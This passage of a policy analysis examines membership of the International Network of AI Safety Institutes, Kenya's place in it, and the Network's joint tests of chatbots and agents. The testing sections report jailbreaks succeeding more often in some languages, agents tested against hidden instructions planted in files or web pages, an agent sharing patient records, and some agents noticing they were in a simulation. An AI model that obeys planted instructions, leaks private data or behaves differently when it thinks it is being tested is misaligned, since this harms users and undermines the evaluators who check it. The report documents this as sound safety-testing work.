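Eight of the seventeen are high-income: Chile, Israel, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Saudi Arabia, Spain, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. None of the eight got its own seat, although the EU's seat covers the Netherlands and Spain. The other nine are India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Turkey and Ukraine. Of these, only Kenya got a seat. One admission from such a small group could easily be a special case, but it suggests that the founders weren't looking for rich countries, since they had eight to choose from.

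The size of a country's economy predicts membership a bit better than income per person does. Of the world's fifteen largest economies, seven have their own seat and three more (Germany, Italy and Spain) take part through the EU. The other five are Brazil, China, India, Mexico and Russia, and only Russia is a high-income country. But size doesn't explain why Singapore is a member when Israel, Saudi Arabia and Switzerland, which all have larger economies, are not.

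Countries do not need to be rich to afford an institute. CSIS put the typical annual budget at around $10 million, which is less than 0.01 per cent of Kenya's annual output and about 0.06 per cent of Rwanda's. Either government might well have more urgent uses for the money, but it could afford an institute, whereas a large AI data centre would be out of reach.

The Network's wealth more likely came along with the decision to build it around the G7 and the EU.

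### AI industry and technical staff

CSIS's main argument against a large Network was limited capacity. It warned that even countries with similar values might lack the expertise to contribute, which would make cooperation harder and less effective. If members had been chosen for their capacity, they should have had working institutes when they joined, and the countries with the largest AI industries should be members.

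When the United States published the list of members in September 2024, Australia and Kenya had no institute, and South Korea had only a plan for one. Canada had promised money but published little else. Japan and Singapore were still hiring.

China and India were outside the network, as were two smaller rich countries, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. Chinese companies build some of the world's most capable models, India has a very large software workforce, Israel has a strong technology industry, and the United Arab Emirates has paid for the development of its own large language models. On these grounds, each had a better claim to membership than at least one of the countries that joined.

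Capacity helps to explain who does what inside the Network. CSIS suggested giving more responsibility to the United States, Britain and Singapore, with Kenya and Australia contributing in more specialised ways until their institutes matured. A lack of capacity probably also keeps some countries from trying to join. *Safer together* mentions governments that lack either the capacity or the intention to set up an institute soon. Countries outside the Network have not necessarily been rejected, and it is unclear how many ever wanted to join.

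### Political alignment with the founders

The Network has eight national members besides the United States. Six are formal US military allies (Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan and South Korea), and Singapore is a close security partner. China and Russia, the two most obvious US rivals, are not members.

The American think tank CSIS openly called the Network an opportunity to extend US leadership in governing AI. It noted that the EU AI Office was about to write codes of practice for developers of frontier models, nearly all of them American, and that shared membership would let the US government talk directly to the people writing those codes. By this reasoning, the EU is a valuable member because it regulates AI, whether or not its safety unit is good at testing models.

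This explanation accounts for the absence of China and Russia better than wealth or capacity does. China has a huge AI industry and Russia is a high-income country, so something else must have kept them out. The explanation is also consistent with the membership of Kenya, which had neither a high income nor an institute in 2024. The US government described the group as allies and like-minded partners, which also supports this explanation.

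Political friendship does not fully explain membership, because several friendly countries have no seat of their own. New Zealand belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, whose other four countries (Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States) are members of the Network. Norway was a founding member of NATO. The Philippines has a defence treaty with the United States and signed the ministers' statement in Seoul. Germany and Italy are close allies and signed the leaders' statement, but they did not get their own seats either.

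Geopolitical alignment seems to have kept rivals out, but not to have determined which friendly countries got in. Taking part in the leaders' session in Seoul predicts that much better. Nine of the eleven participants who signed there became founding members, compared with one of the seventeen countries that signed only the ministers' statement. The founders may also have wanted to keep the group small. CSIS thought a larger group would lose some of its "current nimbleness and consensus", which is a reason to leave out a country like New Zealand even if nobody objects to it.

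Germany's entry would help little in judging whether money and technology or political ties matter more for membership, because Germany is rich, technically capable and an American ally. The members' responses to applications from the United Arab Emirates and the Philippines would be better evidence. The United Arab Emirates is rich and has a well-funded AI sector, but it has no mutual defence treaty with the United States. The Philippines has one but is much poorer, having only moved up to the World Bank's upper-middle-income group in July 2026.

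## Kenya, the one member that is not a high-income country

When Kenya joined the Network, it was not a high-income country, had no AI safety institute and had not signed the Seoul Statement. Its GDP per person is about $2,400 a year, compared with roughly $60,000 across the other members as a group. Two years later it still appears to have no institute, although its government plans to build one. Reports on the Network's joint tests nonetheless credit a "Kenya AISI". Kenya does have an energetic technology envoy and several new agreements on AI, most of which include no funding.

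### How Kenya got in

Kenya's membership became public in September 2024, when the US listed the network's members. CSIS noted that Italy and Germany had been candidates and wrote that Kenya would "instead" be the final member at that stage. Nobody has shown that the founders had a fixed number of seats, so including Kenya and leaving out Italy and Germany may have been separate decisions, despite CSIS's wording.

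Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, took the seat. President William Ruto had appointed him in March 2024, and according to Opoku's *What Kenya gets right on AI governance*, no other African country had created such a post. Thigo's office belongs to both the Office of the President and the foreign affairs department and works as a diplomatic mission for technology. The United Nations secretary-general had already put him on a 39-member advisory body on AI in October 2023.

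*Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*, by the state broadcaster KBC, reports that Thigo represented Kenya at the San Francisco meeting of technical experts. He warned there against "fragmented governance that could hold back innovation". Mabonga's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch* reports that he also told the plenary the Network should help make the benefits of innovation "accessible to all nations". Both points make sense for a country that imports its most advanced AI. A developer is unlikely to build a separate version of a model for a market of Kenya's size, so Kenya has more to gain from influencing common rules than from writing its own.

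### Why Kenya?

No government has published a reason for including Kenya, so any specific explanation is an inference. The U.S. Department of Commerce said only that all the members wanted to advance the science of AI safety and recognised the need to share AI's benefits equitably, and dozens of other governments could have said the same.

The timing suggests that the United States brought Kenya into the Network. President Biden received Ruto on a state visit on 23 May 2024, the day after the ministers met in Seoul, and said he would make Kenya a major non-NATO ally, a status that makes military cooperation easier but carries no promise of defence. His administration announced the Network's members four months later. Kenya had also co-sponsored the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which the United States drafted, in March 2024, but this is much weaker evidence because more than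 120 countries backed the resolution.

There is a strategic case for courting Kenya. Munga (2026), in *A Kenya Technology Prosperity Deal Could Help Washington Secure Durable AI Partnerships*, describes Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa as "swing states" that could adopt either American or Chinese AI, and she recommends that Washington start with Kenya. But she was writing two years later, about a different president's policy, so her article doesn't show what Biden's officials were thinking. She also found that no structured AI partnership between the United States and Africa had yet emerged, so Kenya's seat had not led to one.

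The founders may have wanted an African member. Nigeria and Rwanda had also signed the ministers' statement in Seoul, and Nigeria is much larger, but Nairobi has an unusually strong technology sector. M-Pesa, the mobile-money service that the Kenyan company Safaricom launched in 2007, has 34 million customers in Kenya. Global technology companies have opened research centres in the country, according to the Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025). The strength of this sector would be a good reason to pick Kenya to study how people use AI, but a less obvious reason to pick it to test frontier models, which Kenyan companies do not build.

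Kenyan commentators tend to credit Thigo. The Standard's *Kenya's tech envoy named to 2025 Apolitical global AI leaders list* attributes Kenya's entry to his leadership, and Opoku calls the country's diplomacy "a masterclass in deliberate, strategic positioning". Opoku thinks other African countries lack coordination more than resources. Opoku runs an index meant to help African governments learn from one another, and so has some reason to favour an explanation based on diplomacy that they can copy.

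These explanations fit together fairly well. The United States quite possibly wanted an African partner, and Kenya was the easiest to choose because the two countries already had friendly relations and Kenya had an official who worked full-time on technology diplomacy. Neither government has confirmed this.

### Is there a Kenyan institute?

No public record shows that Kenya AISI has a director, staff or a budget, or that a law or order established it.

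The best evidence that Kenya did not already have an institute is the government's AI strategy of March 2025, which lists "Develop a national AI risk and safety institute" among many future projects. The strategy gives the project no host, start date or budget. It measures progress in this area by the number of ethical and safety standards, policies and regulations that Kenya adopts, so the government could meet its target without opening the institute.

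Two African researchers have since described the same gap. According to EthicsLab's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025), Samuel Segun of the Global Centre on AI Governance said in June 2025 that Kenya belonged to the Network but did not yet have a domestic institute. A year later, in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) described Kenya's membership of the Network and a regulatory sandbox as "first steps", but wrote that the country still needed the technical capacity to evaluate imported frontier systems. Orembo sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy, so she would very probably have known about a working institute and mentioned it.

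Kenya's membership still fits the mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which describes members as institutes and "government mandated offices that facilitate AI safety and evaluation". Thigo's office is the most likely candidate for such an office in Kenya, although nothing public indicates that it employs people to test models. "Kenya AISI" is probably a label for whoever does Kenya's share of a joint test.

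| | Position in the latest available sources |
|---|---|
| Representative in the Network | Philip Thigo, special envoy on technology, at the launch in 2024 |
| AI safety institute | In the 2025 strategy as a future project; no known staff, budget or legal basis |
| National AI strategy | In force for 2025–2030, without full funding |
| National AI policy | Still in preparation in September 2026 |
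| AI law | A bill at its second-reading stage in the Senate in August 2026 |
| Regulatory sandbox | Set up by the Communications Authority |

### The strategy, the policy and the bill

The strategy is mainly a plan for economic development. The government wants Kenya to become Africa's leading centre for building AI models, and it puts most of its effort into infrastructure, data, research and skills. It planned to introduce regulation slowly, with a national policy and "soft" rules first, sandboxes to learn from, and an act of parliament "as AI matures in Kenya".

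Money is the main obstacle. The strategy would cost 152 billion shillings, or about $1.18 billion, and the government has yet to fully resolve how to pay for it, according to The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub*. Diarra's *Kenya AI Public Administration Deals Signed In New York, No Money Yet* (2026) reports that the plan was still unfunded in September 2026.

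Running an institute for five years at the typical budget CSIS found in 2024 would cost about 4 per cent of that bill.

Foreign money might well pay for some of it. The International Science Council (2026) found that most funding for AI research in Kenya comes from foreign grants and multinational companies. The strategy also had support from Germany's development ministry, the European Union, and Canadian and British public bodies. Canada, the EU and Britain are also members of the Network. Kenya is formally their equal, but it would find it harder to oppose them on a test if they were also paying its testers.

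In September 2026, Kimaiyo reported in *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* that the national AI policy was still forthcoming. Kenya had no dedicated AI law at the start of 2026 and relied on its Data Protection Act of 2019. On 6 February, the High Court issued an order after an urgent petition, iAfrica (2026) reported. The petitioners argued that the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatened rights such as privacy and equality.

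Two weeks later, Senator Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill appeared. It had its first reading on 2 April and was at second reading in August, according to Mzalendo's online bill tracker entry, *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026). The Senate's digest, *The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (Parliament of Kenya, 2026), explains what the bill would do.

The bill would create an independent AI Commissioner, whose office would assess the risks of AI systems, audit them and monitor those on the market. It could inspect premises and systems, demand information from providers and impose fines. The commissioner would sort systems into four levels of risk. The "high" level would cover systems in critical sectors such as healthcare, education, finance, security and public administration. Anyone deploying a high-risk system would first have to assess its risks and its effect on human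 rights.

The digest mentions no safety institute, but the commissioner's office could do part of an institute's work. It would have legal powers that the British and American institutes lack, which would make it more like the EU AI Office. However, the bill sorts systems largely by where people use them, and it is unclear how the commissioner would treat a general-purpose model that could help with a cyberattack.

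The fines are also small for a large developer. The highest is 5 million shillings, about $39,000, a tiny fraction of what the EU can fine a provider of general-purpose models. The bill's prison terms of up to two years may be the stronger deterrent. Directors who knew of their company's offence and failed to exercise due diligence would also be guilty.

Vellum's *Examining Kenya’s Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges* reports that some technology-policy specialists thought AI legislation premature and too heavily influenced by foreign models, especially the EU's. The government's own strategy partly supports them, because it put the sandboxes before the law. Segun's warning that a law without enforcement can give an illusion of protection seems more serious. Enforcing this one would take many of the same specialists that an institute needs. The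 bill would let the commissioner's office accept grants, gifts and donations, which might pay for some of these specialists but could make the regulator dependent on its donors.

### The sandbox and the declarations of 2026

The Communications Authority, which regulates telecommunications and broadcasting, has set up a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out new AI applications in a controlled setting under the regulator's supervision. This is the closest thing to official AI testing that Kenya is known to have.

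A sandbox trial is very different from the British institute's simulated cyberattacks. It can show, for example, whether a lending app treats informal workers fairly, but not how much damage a skilled attacker could do with the underlying model. It is also a poor way to reach a foreign developer whose chatbot Kenyans already use, since the company has little reason to enter. If the bill passes, the AI Commissioner will run sandboxes but may delegate powers to other statutory regulators, so the Communications Authority might keep this one.

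Kenya's other steps in 2026 were diplomatic. In September, Thigo said that Kenya was working with other countries, including Australia and Britain, on a declaration on AI safety. Discussions had gained momentum after Ruto and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, held a session on AI safety at a summit in Nairobi, according to Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026). The initiative focuses on protecting children. Governments can agree on that fairly easily, and it has more to do with how companies design and sell their products than with the measurement science the Network now works on.

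It is unclear what became of this text. Neither Kenya nor Australia signed the Paris Declaration in November, and no public source shows whether the two documents came out of the same talks.

The agreement with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, went further. On 22 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly in New York, Kenya and Anthropic signed a joint declaration on skills, research, public services, education, health, and "AI safety and evaluation". Capital FM's *Kenya, Anthropic sign framework for responsible AI cooperation* (2026) describes it as a framework under which ministries can negotiate their own programmes. Kenyan law will govern any government data used in these programmes. The office of the prime cabinet secretary and the foreign ministry will guide the work.

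Elizabeth Kelly signed the agreement for Anthropic. In 2024 she was director of the American AI safety institute, which chaired the Network's first meeting. Kenya may therefore have made a useful contact through its seat, although nobody has said that the agreement came about this way.

The declaration recognises a need to strengthen Africa's capacity to evaluate advanced AI, which is what Kenya lacks most. Diarra reported that neither the declaration nor another AI cooperation document that Kenya signed in New York that week came with funding. Kenya and Anthropic have yet to make the agreements that will determine whether Kenyan testers see Anthropic's models before release, as American testers do.

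Kenya's evaluators would also be less independent if Anthropic trained them, because they would learn to judge the company's products partly from the company itself. American and British testers also depend on developers for access, but they have their own laboratories and several developers to compare. Kenya may soon want to check a company's findings for itself. Whitehead (2026) reports in *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* that Anthropic had named Kenya in its threat report days before the signing.

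### What Kenya gains from its seat

The Network's guidance is public, so membership mainly adds a place in its meetings and joint tests, where Kenya has worked on Kiswahili and on fraud.

The Standard's *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules* describes a strategy of using multilateral forums, where small countries have more influence than they do in dealings with a great power. The Network usually works by consensus, so larger economies cannot outvote Kenya if it objects to a joint text. By the same reasoning, Kenya has less leverage in its bilateral deal with Anthropic.

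Formal equality is most useful to a member that can bring a proposal, some data and people to run the test, so Kenya is at a disadvantage without an institute. The specialised role that CSIS had in mind for Kenya could suit it if it took on problems it knows better than the larger institutes do. But that role would also leave those institutes to decide most of what the Network works on.

Kenya's membership may not give it access to the most sensitive results either. Adan and colleagues thought that sharing findings could keep institutes informed even without access to the models. But they also expected companies to be less willing to allow testing if the results would be shared widely, and suggested that members might share some national-security methods only with countries that already share intelligence. Kenya is outside the Five Eyes partnership, so it would probably not receive some of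 this material.

Adan and colleagues proposed joint funding for members that lack resources, but the Network does not appear to have set up any. The money USAID promised at the launch was not specifically for Kenya, and the Trump administration closed the agency in 2025.

The seat has been good for Kenya's reputation. Opoku takes it as a sign that the country has reached "peer status" in AI governance, and cites other successes, including a UN Environment Assembly resolution on AI's environmental impact that Kenya proposed in December 2025. Thigo told The Standard that Kenya was moving from being "merely a user to a creator of technology". These are real diplomatic gains, but a capable envoy with a small office can win a resolution, so they are poor evidence that Kenya has the engineers and computers needed to test a model.

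### Whom Kenya speaks for

Kenya has no formal mandate to represent anyone but itself. The mission statement lists it as one country, and the African Union is not known to have formally asked it to speak for the continent. The European Commission, by contrast, acts for the EU's members under treaties and laws that bind them. If Kenya took a position that Nigeria or Ethiopia disliked, neither country would have a procedure within the Network for correcting it.

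Kenyan officials sometimes speak for Africa. After the environment resolution passed, Thigo said that Africa "cannot afford to be an observer" of the changes AI brings. But Kenya has only about 4 per cent of Africa's people, and many of its neighbours have different interests. A government that hopes to export AI may want lighter rules than one that expects only to buy it. When Kenya launched its AI strategy in 2025, it was only the sixteenth African country to do so, and more than 30 others had no clear plan, according to Opoku.

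A seat in the network represents a government, and some of the harms Segun described come from governments, such as facial-recognition cameras in Zimbabwe and police profiling of activists in Uganda. In Kenya, the High Court petition was a complaint about missing legal protection at home. People with such complaints may not want their government alone to describe the risks they face.

Orembo argues that a seat is the wrong goal if it comes without the means to produce evidence. She separates model risks, such as deception or help with a biological attack, from deployment risks, which arise when institutions put a system to use. One of her examples is an automated welfare system with no way to appeal. A model can pass every frontier safety test and still cause this kind of harm. But she thinks countries outside the Network lose a chance to influence its agenda and test foreign systems, so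 she wants Kenya to keep its seat and build the capacity to support it. For Africa as a whole, she would prefer a shared institute.

Even without a mandate, Kenya can supply evidence that is useful in other countries, though how useful depends on the problem. Segun mentioned criminals in Ghana who impersonate relatives to steal mobile money, and a test that Kenya designed around M-Pesa fraud could probably be adapted for Ghana. Results are harder to generalise across languages, because a model that answers safely in Kiswahili may still fail in Hausa or Amharic. The Network has no member from the countries where most Hausa and Amharic speakers live.

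## The joint tests of AI models: which members did what

The Network's members have published three joint testing exercises. They started with a pilot in November 2024, tested chatbots in ten languages in February 2025, and tested AI agents in July 2025. Singapore and Britain led or helped lead all three. Kenya has no recorded role in the pilot. It checked Kiswahili answers for the language exercise and wrote ten tasks for the agent exercise, but no public document shows it running a model in either.

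There seems to have been no fourth exercise. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, looked for one and had found nothing by October 2026. (Adan also co-wrote the 2024 paper that proposed tiers of membership, but this is a separate study with different co-authors.)

### The pilot

In the pilot, the United States, Britain and Singapore jointly tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, on three benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. The American institute ran one of these, a general-knowledge test in 14 languages. The model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

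The pilot's report names only the three leaders and mentions "input" from other members. Kenya may have helped, but Adan and colleagues found no documented African role in analysing the results for the two African languages.

One lesson was that institutes should agree on their prompts beforehand. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) explains that members did this for the cybersecurity tests in the next exercise, which saved them time when they compared results.

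### Ten languages and five kinds of harm

The language exercise tested whether a model's safeguards still work when users write in a language other than English, and whether the model is still helpful when it refuses a request. It also tested whether a second language model can grade the answers reliably or whether a person has to do it.

Singapore and Japan led this part of the exercise. The members tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, two open-weight models, which anyone can download, but published the scores under the labels "Model A" and "Model B". They tested the models in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

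| Kind of harm | English prompts | What an acceptable answer avoids |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | 251 | Giving up a password or dropping earlier instructions because of a trick |
| Privacy | 148 | Helping someone to obtain private information |
| Intellectual property | 100 | Helping with plagiarism or piracy |
| Violent crime | 100 | Encouraging or enabling violence |
| Non-violent crime | 100 | Helping with crimes such as money laundering |
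| **Total** | **699** | |

The members' figure of more than 6,000 new translations probably assumes that all 699 prompts were translated into each of nine languages, which would make 6,291. Canada's institute translated only 148 of the prompts into Cantonese and 248 into Farsi, which brings the total down to 5,289.

All the prompts came from existing datasets. The jailbreaking prompts came from Meta, 48 of the privacy prompts from Japan's National Institute of Informatics, and the other 400 from MLCommons, an industry consortium. So the members chose among harms that American and Japanese organisations had already defined.

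Singapore ran the prompts in all ten languages on Moonshot, its open-source testing software. A third model, the "judge", marked each answer as acceptable or unacceptable and noted whether it was a refusal. Staff at the institutes then read the answers in languages they knew, following a guide Singapore had written. If a person and the judge disagreed, the person's verdict counted. Australia and Japan also reran the tests in Mandarin and Japanese to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results.

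### How well the safeguards held

The models usually did best in English, but their results in every other language came within about 10 to 15 per cent of their English results. Model A gave acceptable answers more than 80 per cent of the time in every language and averaged 85.1 per cent. Model B gave them more than 60 per cent of the time in every language and averaged 73.7 per cent. The choice of model therefore mattered about as much as the choice of language.

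Jailbreaking was the big exception. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half of the jailbreaking prompts acceptably. In Japan's analysis, attacks on one model succeeded 63.7 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 per cent in English. Korea's institute looked at 127 cases in which a model's answers differed between Korean and English. In 98 of them the attack had worked only in Korean, and in 29 only in English.

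English was not always the safest language. On privacy, it scored about 8 per cent below the best other language for Model A and about 14 per cent below it for Model B.

When the models refused a request, they generally gave reasons or suggested a legal alternative, whatever the language. Annotators found this extra information less useful in Farsi than in English. Refusals in Farsi, French, Japanese and Korean were also less direct, which the members attributed to politeness.

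Some of the good scores are misleading because a model can pass by misunderstanding the prompt. France's institute describes a prompt that tried to make a model break its instructions by decoding a scrambled sentence. The model decoded it wrongly, and its answer counted as acceptable. The Telugu annotator found many answers that were harmless only because they were irrelevant to the prompt. A model could therefore become less safe in Telugu as it gets better at the language, at least for a while.

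In Kiswahili, the two models' scores differed by up to 31 percentage points within a single kind of harm. Kenya's annotators found that the models sometimes misread prompts, repeated them back or mixed Kiswahili with English. The models also made things up more often than in English. Some answers gave partial instructions for an illegal activity before explaining that it was illegal. In one case, a model refused to reveal a secret word but revealed it anyway. The Kenyan analysis gives examples of these failures but does not count them, so it is hard to tell how common each was.

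### When the judge and the annotators disagreed

In six of the ten languages, the judge disagreed with the human annotators more than 5 per cent of the time: Japanese (18.9 per cent), Telugu (15.0), Mandarin (10.6), Farsi (8.9), French (8.3) and Korean (6.7). Usually, the model had given a warning and then helped anyway, and the judge had treated the warning as sufficient.

These percentages make the judge look better than it was, because most answers were acceptable and easy to grade. Japan published a fuller breakdown for the 400 MLCommons prompts. Across the two models, its annotators found 111 answers unacceptable. The judge missed 59 of these, but it never rejected an answer that the annotators had accepted. Such a judge can find some of the bad answers, but when it finds none, that is weak evidence that there are none.

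Kiswahili was among the four languages with 5 per cent disagreement or less. Japan's institute pointed out that the annotators could see the judge's verdicts and the models' names while grading, which may have influenced them and lowered the disagreement. In the agent exercise, Singapore kept the judges' verdicts off the main grading sheet, and disagreement over Kiswahili was far higher. The tasks were also harder, so the change in procedure can't explain all of the increase.

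The members reported one run per language, after checking that repeated runs in a few languages gave similar results. They also had few annotators, with only one person grading all the answers in Farsi and one in Telugu. Korea had four reviewers, who often disagreed with one another and sometimes changed their minds on a second reading. Differences of a few points between languages are therefore too small to be reliable.

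Even careful annotators need to know which country's law to apply. Canada's institute translated its Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong but graded the answers as if the users were Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. As a result, a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land" no longer tested for piracy, because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada.

Britain led a separate cybersecurity strand, testing Mistral Large on 40 hacking tasks and about 130,000 shorter samples. France supplied one of the two benchmarks, and Japan and Korea translated test material. Singapore AISI reports lessons about method from this work but no scores.

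### Testing agents on leaks and fraud

In 2025, nine members tested AI agents, which are models that use tools such as an email account or a web browser (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026). The United States did not take part.

Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It covered nine languages, with Hindi added and Cantonese and Malay dropped. Each language had 156 tasks, and the agents used simulated tools, so no real money or data could go astray. The tasks put an agent in one of three situations:

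- A user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport. The agent passes if it refuses.
- A user asks for something harmless, but a file or web page contains a hidden instruction, for instance to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passes if it does the task and ignores the instruction.
- A user makes a harmless request that could go wrong, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which contains a password. The agent passes if it leaves the password out or asks what to do.

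Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, about an eighth of the total, and the tools they needed. Some of the tasks covered phishing and impersonation. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* credits both France and Kenya with new tasks, but France's 13 came from an existing public benchmark. Kenya's are the only tasks that the dataset list describes as written for the exercise.

The agents did badly. A large closed model passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average, and a smaller open-weight one passed 23 per cent. (These were called Models A and B, as in the language exercise, but they are not the same pair.) In its best language, the larger model passed about 57 per cent. Even jailbreaking, the weakest category in the earlier exercise, had scored better than that overall.

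Models seem to be less safe as agents than as chatbots, though the two exercises used different models and prompts. Agents also failed if they could not use their tools, so the pass rate does not separate unsafe agents from incompetent ones. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks. A few agents said they were in a simulation, so their behaviour may be weaker evidence of what they would do with a real bank account.

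In Kiswahili the two agents together passed 35 per cent of the tasks, compared with about 40 per cent in English. With 312 results, the margin of error on the Kiswahili figure is about five points either way, so this is weak evidence that the agents were less safe in Kiswahili. The difference between the models is much clearer, as one passed 51 per cent and the other 20 per cent. The weaker model often switched to English and failed all 29 tasks in which a malicious user tried to obtain sensitive information. The stronger one agreed to share patient records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them.

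Two judge models graded the agents this time, and they disagreed with human annotators on about 23 and 28 per cent of tasks on average. The judges did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and both disagreed with Kenya's annotators on roughly 40 per cent of Kiswahili tasks. A government that relied on such a judge to test Kiswahili services would need people to check much of its work.

### Testing agents on hacking

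Britain led the cybersecurity strand. Only Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran the tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). They tested two open-weight models on two sets of hacking puzzles, Cybench and Intercode. Kenya, Canada and Korea helped analyse the records of what the agents had done. The American institute did not take part, but the testers used its code to run Cybench.

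The aim was to find out which settings change a test's result. The choice of benchmark mattered most by far. Agents solved almost no extra puzzles when allowed to process 5 million tokens (pieces of words) instead of 2.5 million. Ten attempts made the results only slightly more certain than five.

Raising the "temperature", which makes a model's output more random, worsened one model's performance. Seah and colleagues identify it as Model E, but UK AISI calls it Model F in its summary. The full report's separate analysis of temperature also points to Model E, so the summary is probably wrong.

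Faulty test environments were a bigger worry. Agents ran into bugs in their virtual machines on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. They could still have solved these tasks another way, but the scores may understate what the models could do.

### Who designed the tests and who ran them

Adan and colleagues separate two kinds of power over an evaluation. Design authority is the power to decide what to test, what counts as harm and how to score the answers. Infrastructure authority is control of the computers, data, money and model access the evaluation needs. They also split design authority into setting the rules and contributing content, such as tasks or translations, under someone else's rules.

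Depending on who holds which power, they distinguish four arrangements:

- **extractive collaboration**, in which a group supplies data, labour or some of the design to an evaluation that others control;
- **dependent innovation**, in which it designs the evaluation but needs other people's resources to run it;
- **constrained independence**, in which it designs and runs the evaluation but lacks the means to expand it or keep it going;
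- **execution without design**, in which it runs tests that others designed.

They then used the reports on the three exercises to record what each member did. In the table, helping with design includes members writing new tasks or measures and running their own variation of a test. "Support" means translation, annotation, analysis or advice.

| Member | Pilot | Language exercise | Agent exercise |
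|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led, ran models | Led, ran models | Led, ran models |
| United Kingdom | Led, ran models | Led, ran models | Led, ran models |
| United States | Led, ran models | Support | Did not take part |
| Japan | Not documented | Led, ran models | Support |
| Australia | Not documented | Helped with design, ran models | Helped with design, ran models |
| France | Not documented | Helped with design | Helped with design, ran models |
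| South Korea | Not documented | Support | Helped with design, ran models |
| European Union | Not documented | Support | Ran models |
| Canada | Not documented | Support | Support |
| Kenya | Not documented | Support | Helped with design |

The members that led an exercise also ran models in it. Australia, France, Kenya and South Korea were not leaders but contributed substantially to the design of the agent exercise. Of these four, only Kenya has no record of running a model. It did annotation for the language exercise and designed tasks for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran those tasks and scored them with its own instruments.

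Income does not fully explain this pattern. Canada is rich and has an institute and a budget, but there is no record of it running a model in any exercise. The EU AI Office is the clearest case of a member running tests that others had designed, in its case hacking tests. Japan had helped lead the language exercise, but in the agent exercise it only translated, annotated and analysed.

Like Kenya, Australia had no institute at the time, but it ran models in both later exercises. For the first of these, it drew on researchers from its national science agency, a university and several smaller organisations, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Existing research groups with computers may matter more for this work than an official institute does.

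### Twelve African projects

Adan and colleagues also applied their framework to twelve evaluation projects involving Africa between 2022 and 2025. Two of the twelve are Kenya's parts in the joint tests, so only ten provide separate evidence.

| Project | Arrangement | Who held design authority | Who held infrastructure authority | African team's independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya in the language exercise | Extractive | Outsiders | Outsiders | None |
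| Kenya in the agent exercise | Extractive | Shared | Outsiders | Minimal |
| Georgia Tech and Google: medical models | Extractive | Outsiders | Outsiders | Not assessed |
| Barcelona: fetal ultrasound | Extractive | Outsiders | Outsiders | Not assessed |
| Uhura: science and truthfulness in six languages | Dependent | Africans | Outsiders | Partial |
| AfroBench: 64 languages | Dependent | Africans | Outsiders | Partial |
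| IrokoBench: 17 languages | Dependent | Africans | Outsiders | Partial |
| Qhala: critique of a medical benchmark | Dependent | Africans | None needed | Critique only |
| Rwanda-led review of AI in universities | Dependent | Africans | None needed | Analysis only |
| Lelapa AI: a small language model | Constrained | Africans | Shared | Partial |
| Sunbird AI: speech recognition | Constrained | Africans | Africans | High |
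| SAfriSenti: sentiment in tweets | Constrained | Africans | Africans | High |

Their main finding is that teams with authority over design but not infrastructure were never more than partly independent. They acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. The individual cases are therefore more informative.

Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench used benchmarks designed by their own researchers but relied on credits from companies, some of whose models they tested. IrokoBench had to combine five short-term sources of support. Researchers in this position can publish what they like, but they may be unable to test the next model if a company does not renew its credits.

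Money for computers was not always the obstacle. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, used about 20 hours of high-end computing for its study, paid for by the Hewlett Foundation. The South African universities behind SAfriSenti managed with their own machines, some paid cloud services and volunteers. The Barcelona team trained its model on one ordinary graphics card, but the African hospitals in its study only collected scans. These projects all cost much less than testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities, so they don't show that an African institute could do such testing on a small grant.

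The ratings also depend on a debatable way of classifying funding. Adan and colleagues count a charity's grant as the evaluator's own resource, because the funder can't withdraw it at will, but a company's credits as only partly the evaluator's own. This is reasonable for a single study, but over several years a grant can run out just as credits can, and then Sunbird would look less independent.

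### What the documents cannot show

The joint tests' reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, so "not documented" means only that nobody reported a member running a model. The member may still have run one. The records also can't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run models but could not, or were happy to leave this to Singapore. Adan and colleagues acknowledge these limits and plan to interview participants.

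Their coding has at least one small gap. They credit Canada with Cantonese and Farsi in the language exercise, but Vij and colleagues also credit it with Telugu. The omission does not affect the broad pattern, since the Telugu work was also annotation and analysis.

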